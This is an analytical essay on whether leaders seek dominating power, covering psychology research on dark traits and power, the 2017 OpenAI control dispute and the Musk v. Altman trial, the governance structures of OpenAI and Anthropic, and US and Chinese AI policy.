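Researchers who study national leaders usually have to ask other people about them. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians. In 80 percent of the studies, experts or members of the public rated the politicians, and only seven studies involved any politicians directly.

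*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, 2020) is the largest comparison of autocrats with other leaders. Its data contain ratings of 157 political leaders by more than 1,800 experts on politics and elections. According to the University of Amsterdam (2020), the autocrats scored very high on the Dark Triad. This is consistent with ruthless people seeking absolute power. But the experts knew which leaders were autocrats, and someone who has watched a ruler jail his opponents will naturally rate him as callous, so we can't tell from the ratings whether he was callous before he took power.

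Agreement among experts does not solve this problem. *Nuclear psychopathy* (2025) asked experts to estimate psychopathic traits in Cold War leaders and found that their combined ratings were highly reliable. But experts who have read the same biographies may agree and still be wrong.

Knowledge of the outcome may also distort a comparison of 19 American presidents who served between 1897 and 2009. Neuroscience News' *US Presidential Narcissism Linked to Longer Wars* reports that the eight with above-average narcissism spent an average of 613 days at war, compared with 136 days for the other eleven. The link remained after the researchers controlled for several other influences on the length of wars. But with only eight presidents in the group, one or two long wars can account for much of the average.

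Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make the most direct argument that such personalities threaten the future. They observe that dictators who seemed to have strongly elevated dark traits presided over several of the worst atrocities in history. They write that if such a person controlled advanced AI, he might take over the world, with nobody left to restrain his cruelty, and rule it forever, since the technology might also keep him from dying. Even before then, he would be more likely to ignore warnings about unsafe AI and to make threats.

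Althaus and Baumann agree that ideology, war and political collapse help cause atrocities, but argue that it also matters who is in charge, since some people with nearly unlimited power, such as Marcus Aurelius and Mikhail Gorbachev, used it relatively well. They acknowledge that their evidence is weak, since historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They say they are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders make international conflict and similar dangers worse.

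Dark traits can also make well-meant power-seeking more dangerous. *What is malevolence* stresses that people with these traits may have sincere moral convictions, and describes a narcissist who believes that only he can save the world. He would overestimate his chance of success and how well he would rule, so he might try to take power when a more modest person with the same intentions would not.

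### Does power change people?

Studies of existing leaders can't separate the effects of power from the traits of the people who seek it, but an experiment that assigns power at random can. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, reports such an experiment with students at a Swiss business school.

In the first experiment, 162 randomly chosen leaders decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers, who were in the same room but did not know who their leader was. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could accept this, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points and leave the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders could also take 150 more points and leave the follower with 180 fewer. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, who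 split any loss among them. Each leader made one decision, for real money.

The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the selfish options, which left the group as a whole worse off.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Beforehand, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants what a responsible leader should do and told everyone the result. About 3 percent favored the selfish option. All leaders began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them received two more, and after ten rounds they also received the very selfish option. The other 96 gained no power.

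Leaders who gained power became more selfish. The estimated chance that such a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent in the first stage to 25 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third. For leaders without extra power, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. Among leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not be selfish, 47 percent of those without extra power kept to that standard in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

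Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty were less selfish at the start, but power changed them just as much as it changed the others. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

### Change or temptation?

Bendahan and colleagues think power corrupts by making people feel less bad about breaking a rule. But leaders with more power also faced different choices. Suppose a student would feel as bad about cheating a follower as about losing 100 points. She would refuse to cheat for 50 points but agree to for 150, even though her character hasn't changed. Having three followers also reduces each follower's loss from 60 points to 20, which may make the cheating easier to excuse.

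The second experiment gives some support to this simpler explanation. When leaders gained two followers, the increase in selfishness was small and could have been due to chance. The large increase came when they gained the more profitable option. In *Does power corrupt the mind*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues also found that having more options made leaders more self-interested, while having more followers did so only indirectly, and the evidence for that was weak.

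There is some evidence that power changes how people see themselves. Mead (2018) found that, among people with high testosterone, gaining power increased the part of narcissism that involves exploiting others and feeling entitled to special treatment. This is closer to a real change in motive, though we can't tell from such a test whether the change lasts after the experiment ends.

Leaders who are tempted by power may be as dangerous as leaders who are changed by it, but the difference matters to anyone choosing a leader. A good enough test could in principle identify dangerous candidates in advance if power only reveals what people would do for a large enough reward, but even a perfect test could not if power changes them. In that case, rivals would also be right to worry that a restrained state might become aggressive as it neared dominance.

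### Can power make people better?

Power may bring out good motives as well as bad ones. *Does power corrupt or enable* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) studied 173 working adults and 102 students, and measured their moral identity, meaning how important it was to them to be caring, fair and generous. In the student experiment, as described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, some students wrote about a time when they had felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. Each then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved their own chance of winning a prize, but if people took too much, nobody would win anything.

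Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about feeling powerful, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. The survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. If this is right, power makes the differences between people larger, so it matters more who the leader is.

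Bendahan and colleagues found no such effect for honesty. This may be because honesty differs from moral identity, or because Bendahan's leaders had real power while DeCelles's students only remembered having some.

Psychologists call a task like the essay about feeling powerful a prime. Citing the criticism of such methods in *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014), Bendahan and colleagues warn that participants may guess what the experimenter expects and behave accordingly, and that imagining power may not have the same effects as having it.

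Some well-known findings of this type have also failed to replicate. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had recalled having power were worse at seeing things from other people's point of view. Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated one of those experiments at many universities for *Many Labs 3* (2016) and found almost no effect. In a 2010 experiment with 42 people, standing in a confident pose appeared to raise testosterone and make people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated it in 2015 with 200 people, who reported feeling more powerful after the pose but showed no change in hormones or willingness to take risks. Dana Carney, one of the original researchers, later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

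These failures do not refute DeCelles's result, which concerns a different behavior. But her experiment was small and used the same kind of prime, and its result depends on an interaction between two variables, which is harder to detect reliably than a simple effect. The survey of working adults does not fully make up for these weaknesses, because people who felt powerful at work may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues are stronger evidence because they involved more people, real money and real control over what others received.

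### From small sums to a decisive advantage

Followers in these money games can't vote, strike, rebel or retaliate, so only the leader's own preferences limit the leader. In that respect, the games resemble a decisive strategic advantage more closely than ordinary politics does. Bendahan's experiments show that under those conditions many ordinary people break a rule they have just endorsed. More than half did so at least once even without gaining any power. A leader's promise of restraint before gaining a decisive advantage, even if sincere, is therefore weak evidence of how that leader will use it.

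The games are much weaker evidence of how often leaders would try to dominate the world. The leaders in the second experiment earned about 59 dollars on average, and the worst they could do was leave a stranger with less money. A person who takes a few dollars from a fellow student may still be horrified by the thought of subjugating a country. A far larger prize is more tempting but also raises far stronger moral objections, and no laboratory can measure which grows faster. The players were also students who became leaders by chance, acted anonymously and decided alone, whereas a head of state has usually spent decades seeking office, acts in public and has advisers who may object or encourage.

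The money games are also a better measure of greed than of a wish for power. Selfish leaders in Bendahan's experiments wanted the points, and there is no sign that any enjoyed ruling their followers.

The effect of power on ordinary people may matter more than the selection of people with dark traits into leadership. As a rough illustration, suppose that anyone with strongly elevated dark traits would certainly use a decisive advantage to dominate, and that anyone else would do so with probability 0.1. If 4.5 percent of leaders have such traits, the chance that a given leader would try to dominate is 14 percent. If selection doubles their share to 9 percent, the chance rises to 18 percent. But if holding the advantage also raises everyone else's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance rises to 36 percent. Even screening out every leader with such traits would then leave a 30 percent chance.

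No study seems to have measured any of these traits directly in leaders of AI companies, and *What is malevolence* lists their distribution among AI developers as an open question. Research on other executives is only a rough guide, because founders of AI companies often have technical backgrounds and did not rise through a large organization as AT&T's managers did. Public speeches and interviews are not enough for a diagnosis, and a questionnaire would be easy to cheat. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that people can't manipulate, though they warn that others could misuse such tests. Until these tests exist, the best evidence about these executives is their behavior, their companies' written records, and their co-founders' statements about them.

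## The record of AI developers

Public statements of aims deserve the least weight as evidence of motive, because an executive who wants to look harmless can easily publish a reassuring essay. Private messages are better evidence, because people write them to get something done and seldom expect the public to read them. Witnesses in court face a penalty for lying, though most of them have something to gain or lose. Charters and voting rules show how much power a company's founders actually gave up.

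Most of the evidence from private writing is about OpenAI, because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued it in 2024 and the lawsuit made its leaders' emails, texts and diaries public. No lawsuit has revealed as much about the founders of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's founders may look more preoccupied with power than their rivals only because more of their private writing is public.

### The 2017 fight over OpenAI

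OpenAI began partly as a defense against Google, which had bought DeepMind, the laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December the two men founded OpenAI as a nonprofit with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others.

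By 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit include a plan that Sutskever sent to Musk and Brockman that July. It called for the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which would give OpenAI a real chance to set the conditions under which AGI was created. The founders wanted to get far ahead because they feared that someone else would. Brockman expected a government project to follow eventually, but put question marks in place of a date.

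A for-profit company could raise the money, but the founders had to agree on who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own 50 to 60 percent of the shares. He also wanted to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members and probably 16. He added that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

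However, ending Musk's control would have required his consent. Under his plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and kept 57 percent of the votes for as long as he liked. If they had let the board grow, as he may have intended, his share would have fallen to 33 percent at 12 seats and 25 percent at 16.

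Brockman and Sutskever had worried about this for weeks. In late August Shivon Zilis, acting as a go-between, told Musk that their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start a company.

On September 20 the two men put their objection in a letter to Musk and Altman. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him. As the company neared AGI, he might choose to keep that control "despite current intent to the contrary". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could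 become a dictator if he chose to.

The letter contains no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anyone. Sutskever and Brockman thought Musk might change his mind later, when nobody could stop him, though they did not accuse him of lying. A weaker state has the same worry about a restrained but rising rival. They also rejected Musk's assurance that their freedom to quit would restrain him. They wrote that the company would matter much more than any individual in it once it was really on its way to AGI.

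Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would give no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he would be a fool paying for their startup. He then withdrew the terms they had been discussing. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and published them to win a lawsuit, but the copy of the letter in the court file differs from the published one by only a few words, none of them about control.

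### What did Musk want control for?

Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. The wish seems genuine. Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026) reports that the board of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since approved an award of 200 million shares with extra votes, conditional on the company reaching a value of $7.5 trillion and a million people living in a permanent colony on Mars.

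Wanting to fund a city on Mars explains only why Musk demanded shares, since shares without votes would have paid for it just as well. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he wanted the votes because he had suffered in the past from not having full control. Neither reason explains well why, according to the letter of September 20, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

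That detail is the closest thing in the emails to evidence of intrinsic power-seeking, but it isn't proof. Someone who trusts only his own judgment will want to be visibly in charge of anything important, whatever he wants to do with it. Altman later testified that Musk was like this. Musk's anger also has an innocent explanation, since the two men had seemed ready to accept his terms a week earlier and admitted in the letter that they had held back their concerns.

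Musk's next actions are consistent with his strongly preferring control to either money or influence. In January 2018 he proposed that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI, and he left the board the next month after the others declined. OpenAI says that he later turned down several offers of shares. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI.

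### Questions for Altman

In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation" and how it connected to his political goals.

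They also credited Altman with standing his ground on who would control AGI in the long run, a question they had been ready to ignore. His stand helped keep Musk from getting that power, but a rival for the same job would have done that too, so it doesn't show whether Altman wanted power for himself. Altman replied to the group that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in the two men, found some of their messages childish, and planned to step away for ten days to think.

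These questions show that two colleagues who had worked with Altman for almost two years, and who wanted the partnership to succeed, could not tell what drove him, though they don't show that his motives were bad. Foreign governments have much less information when they try to judge the intentions of an AI company's leaders.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized themselves. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and they had thought their shares were good enough. This rare admission suggests that people who only want to get rich may help someone who wants to dominate.

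### Musk v. Altman

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit to enrich themselves. He asked the court to remove both men and to award the nonprofit up to 150 billion dollars in damages. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was trying to hurt a competitor. Each of the four founders who testified had a lot at stake, so their most useful testimony is what did not help them.

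| Witness | What he stood to gain or lose | What he said or wrote against that interest |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | He ran a rival company and wanted Altman and Brockman removed | Running xAI for profit creates some safety risk |
| Altman | His job, and an indirect interest in OpenAI | There have been times when he did not tell the truth |
| Brockman | His job and a stake worth almost 30 billion dollars | His 2017 diary called converting the nonprofit without Musk "pretty morally bankrupt" |
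| Sutskever | A stake worth about 7 billion dollars, and a rival company of his own | He regretted his part in removing Altman in 2023 |

Musk did not deny that he had sought control. He testified that he expected his majority stake to shrink quickly as investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He thought his co-founders had broken an agreement so that they could own as much of the company as possible. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he compared the plan to Tesla, where his stake has fallen from a majority to about 15 percent. The comparison supports his claim about shares but not his claim about control, because he still runs Tesla.

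According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. If true, this is stronger evidence than anything in the emails that Musk may have wanted to keep control, since someone who really meant to give it up would lose little by signing. But the account comes mainly from Altman, whose job was at stake.

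Altman also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk answered that maybe it should pass to his children. OpenAI had published a similar account before the trial, so Altman did not invent the story on the stand, but both versions come from the same side and don't establish that it is accurate. Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI, described Musk's push for a controlling stake more mildly, testifying that it "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

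Brockman's diary may be the best evidence, because he wrote it for himself. Musk's lawyers quoted an entry from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI published more of the entry and explained that he was considering a commitment that he never made. In the longer version, Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that they had a "great position of power". Elsewhere in the diary that year, he asked what would take him to a billion dollars. He also recorded that Sutskever thought it would be immoral to push Musk out, and they did not push him out. The diary describes a man who wanted the mission to succeed, wanted to be rich, wanted to beat Musk at raising money and worried about being honest, so any account that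 gives him a single motive is probably wrong.

On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and Musk's lawyer said they would appeal. The jurors only had to find that Musk knew about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued, so they did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away its staff to build a rival.

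Even a ruling on the main question would have provided little evidence about whether anyone wanted power. The legal question is whether a person breached a trust, and someone might do that out of greed or ambition, or because a charity could not afford the computers needed to compete with Google.

### When OpenAI's board fired Altman

OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit board in charge to guard against the danger of a dictator. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns and left that board in control. The directors had a duty to the mission and could dismiss the chief executive.

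OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified that no single event led to the decision, Ortutay and O'Brien report. Over time the directors had come to doubt Altman's honesty, and she said that he resisted their oversight. Sutskever, also a director, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he prepared a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest. A law firm that OpenAI later hired concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

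Altman was back within five days. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not make anybody work for his replacement. The employees may have been loyal to him, or thought the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. Each person had to guess what the others would do, as in a coup. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, staying meant working for a company with few employees left.

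OpenAI's employees could decide the outcome of this episode because the company could not function without them. They therefore had power too, although people often take the episode as proof that Altman had too much. If AI did most of the company's research, a mass resignation would matter much less, and the outcome would depend on who controlled the AI. That could favor a board trying to remove a dangerous executive, or an executive who had locked the board out.

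Sutskever confirmed that after firing Altman, OpenAI's remaining directors met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The board was trying to check Altman's power, but the merger risked concentrating power in another way, by putting two of the leading AI developers under a single management. Sutskever said he was not excited about the idea.

### OpenAI's new structure

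In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the caps on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors and owns shares that OpenAI valued at about 130 billion dollars in January 2026.

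Formally, the nonprofit still controls OpenAI, as the founders intended. Musk's lawyers argued that the business now effectively controls the nonprofit (Ruwitch 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). They had a motive to say so, but the argument has some merit. When the new structure began, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the directors who oversee the business are largely overseeing themselves. State officials, rather than the nonprofit's own board, also seem to have been the ones who kept the nonprofit in control in 2025.

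### Anthropic's trust

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic and tried to solve the same problem differently. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Their special Class T stock lets them elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that in the original design the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

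By October 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust had the right to fill four of them. One of the four was vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had elected three of the remaining directors, and shareholders had elected the other three, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive breaks ties. The trust's directors could not outvote the others while the seat was empty, but the trustees could have given them a majority by filling it. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public.

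Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, and its filings changed the balance of control again. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the seven founders together received 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose. The filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The trust still elects most of the board. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

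Anthropic's founders gave up less control to investors than OpenAI's founders thought possible in 2017. The company has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), it still expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. If investors want shares in a company badly enough, it can apparently raise the money for advanced AI without giving up control.

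How reassuring this is depends on what the founders want. The rules that keep shareholders from forcing Anthropic to chase profit also keep them from removing founders who misuse their position. A majority shared by seven people is safer than one held by a single person, provided the seven decide independently. Musk's 2017 plan for OpenAI would have given one person initial control of the board, with no outside trust. But Anthropic's trust seems never to have fought the founders over anything important, so nobody knows whether it would win. OpenAI's board also looked strong, but after it fired Sam Altman in 2023, he returned as chief executive within days.

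### What the companies say they want

Almost every AI executive says that no one person or company should control AGI. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders believed no one should have that control, "no matter how good their intents are." Such statements are very weak evidence of restraint. Suppose that an executive is equally likely to be restrained or ambitious, that every restrained executive would say this, and that 95 percent of ambitious ones would too. Hearing an executive say it then raises the probability of restraint from 50 to 51 percent.

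Statements are more informative when they are awkward for the speaker or specific enough to check later. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a checkable promise. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. An organization that wanted AGI to go well, and did not mind who built it, would make such a promise and keep it. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify, and it is still competing with other developers.

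Dario Amodei has openly argued for dominance by a group of countries, rather than by his company. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped that its opponents would eventually find it better to stop competing. This strategy is instrumental power-seeking, and if the lead became large enough, it would give the coalition a decisive strategic advantage. The outcome would then depend on whether its members remained restrained.

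His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), pays more attention to that danger. He still put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also included democratic governments and AI companies. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. Companies control the data centers and the best models, know most about how to use them, and can influence the huge numbers of people who talk to their products every day. The warning invites scrutiny of Anthropic as well as its rivals, so it is somewhat better evidence than a general promise, though an executive could also write it to seem trustworthy.

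In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Capability limits would make it harder for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, and the leading company would give up the most, because followers could catch up while it waited. But "human control" doesn't specify which humans, and a developer that promises to stop if all the others do gives up nothing until they agree.

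### Profit, safety, prestige or control?

The four motives often lead to the same behavior, since a company needs money, talent and a strong position to pursue any of them. They should lead to different choices when the company has to give something up.

| Main motive | What the company should do when it must choose |
|---|---|
| Profit | Trade votes for money, and sell to any lawful customer who pays |
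| Safety | Accept delays and lost sales even if rivals don't, and let outsiders stop it |
| Prestige | Insist on being first and getting the credit, but share power afterwards |
| Control | Refuse money that comes with votes, and resist any attempt to remove its leaders |

OpenAI's record fits a profit motive fairly well, since it loosened its limits on investors' returns whenever it needed more capital. But it would have had to do much the same even if it only wanted to pay for the computers its mission required. Profit explains Altman's own conduct less well, because he has no direct stake in the company. His insistence on the CEO title in 2017 and his reported resistance to oversight point more toward prestige or control, though the directors who described that resistance had just tried to fire him.

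Anthropic gave up defense contracts rather than drop two restrictions on the military's use of its model, which a company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to do. Concern for safety would explain the refusal, but so would a wish to keep control over how others use its technology, or to be admired for refusing. The founders' votes are just as ambiguous. People who believe that careless rivals could destroy the world will want control for the sake of safety, and outsiders can't easily tell them from people who want control for its own sake.

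One way to distinguish concern for safety from desire for power is to ask whether developers would let somebody equally careful have the technology instead. The industry's history is discouraging. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build their own models. Musk started xAI, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. All of them spoke of safety, but hardly any joined an existing project to improve it. They may have judged correctly that the existing projects were dangerous. But each new company gave the others one more rival to fear, so the founders' distrust produced the race they said they wanted to prevent.

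The emails and testimony are about who should control a company. Wanting to run one's own company is common and mostly harmless, so they don't show that any of these people would try to dominate the world. They do show that several of the people closest to the technology thought who controlled it was important enough to lose a fortune or a friendship over. In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

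A better test would be whether a company accepts a limit that weakens its position while it is ahead, and lets outsiders verify that it complies. Anthropic has gone part of the way. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but does not commit to slowing down unless the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company would say this whether it only feared its rivals or wanted to beat them.

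## The record of the United States and China on AI

Lawsuits have made some AI executives' emails public, but no court has done the same for the private deliberations of the American and Chinese governments, so evidence about the two governments' aims comes mostly from what they publish, fund and do. A government with a large AI program might want to dominate other countries, lead the world in a valuable industry, or keep a rival from pulling too far ahead. It would support data centers in all three cases, so the most useful evidence is conduct that only one of these aims explains well.

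### What the American plan asks for

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. In its opening statement, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is weaker evidence of a bid for a decisive strategic advantage than it sounds. The phrase is about technology, and the same sentence gives a defensive reason for it, that competitors are racing to exploit AI too. Trump's administration also uses "dominance" loosely. Its National Energy Dominance Council tries to increase American energy production, and Trump's June 2025 order on "drone dominance" dealt largely with flight rules, manufacturing and exports.

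The plan contains more than 90 measures. Many would speed up innovation at home by cutting regulation, discouraging state AI laws, supporting open models and getting government agencies, especially the Pentagon, to use more AI. Others would make it easier to build data centers, chip factories and power lines, and would train electricians. Abroad, the government would sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, enforce export controls more strictly and oppose Chinese influence in the bodies that set international standards.

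Nearly all of this is consistent with a government wanting its companies to win a market. A few measures are military, such as giving the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency, but none is a plan to disarm a rival. But a government would keep such a plan secret, and it could use the same data centers to carry it out.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A country that supplied most of the world's AI would have real power over its customers, because it could threaten to cut them off. But they could still govern themselves and look for another supplier, so this power would fall far short of world domination.

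### Who pays for American AI

Most American spending on AI is private. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, up from $800 million in 2021. The companies' figure is about 360 times as large, although the years differ and the Pentagon also pays for AI under other budget headings.

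The US government leaves nearly all spending on AI to companies that answer to shareholders, which it probably would not do if it planned to conquer the world with AI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but the Action Plan contains no such program. The government could still take control later, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it is willing to press a supplier. Private funding is therefore better evidence of what the government wants now than of what it would do with a decisive advantage.

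### Export controls

Export controls are more revealing, because they hold a rival back and cost American companies sales. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. The next month the administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them.

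The US controls on chip sales to China could reflect either a desire to dominate or a fear of Chinese domination, though a government that cared only about revenue would have sold the chips. Only a government acting from fear would lift the controls if China proved that it was no threat, and China has no easy way to prove that. According to Transformer, the Biden administration acted partly on the belief that whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. If that belief is right, the United States would need the same lead to prevent Chinese domination as it would to dominate China.

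The Trump administration took a different view. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia had argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

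The sale is good evidence that, at the time, the administration cared more about commercial leadership than about a decisive advantage. Leaders who expected AGI to decide who rules the world would hardly sell a rival the means of building it in return for a quarter of the price. But the sale is not evidence of restraint, because officials who doubt that the advantage will ever exist have not yet had to decide whether to use it. Their view may also have changed, since BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the chip restrictions again just before Trump met Xi in November 2026.

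### How the idea of a decisive lead reached Washington

American officials got the idea of a decisive lead partly from technology executives. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up with a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

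A commission on AI and national security, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the argument official support in 2021. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Some of the people who then developed the export controls came from research institutes that had studied advanced AI for years. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked on the commission and, before that, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people who worked on AI policy came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

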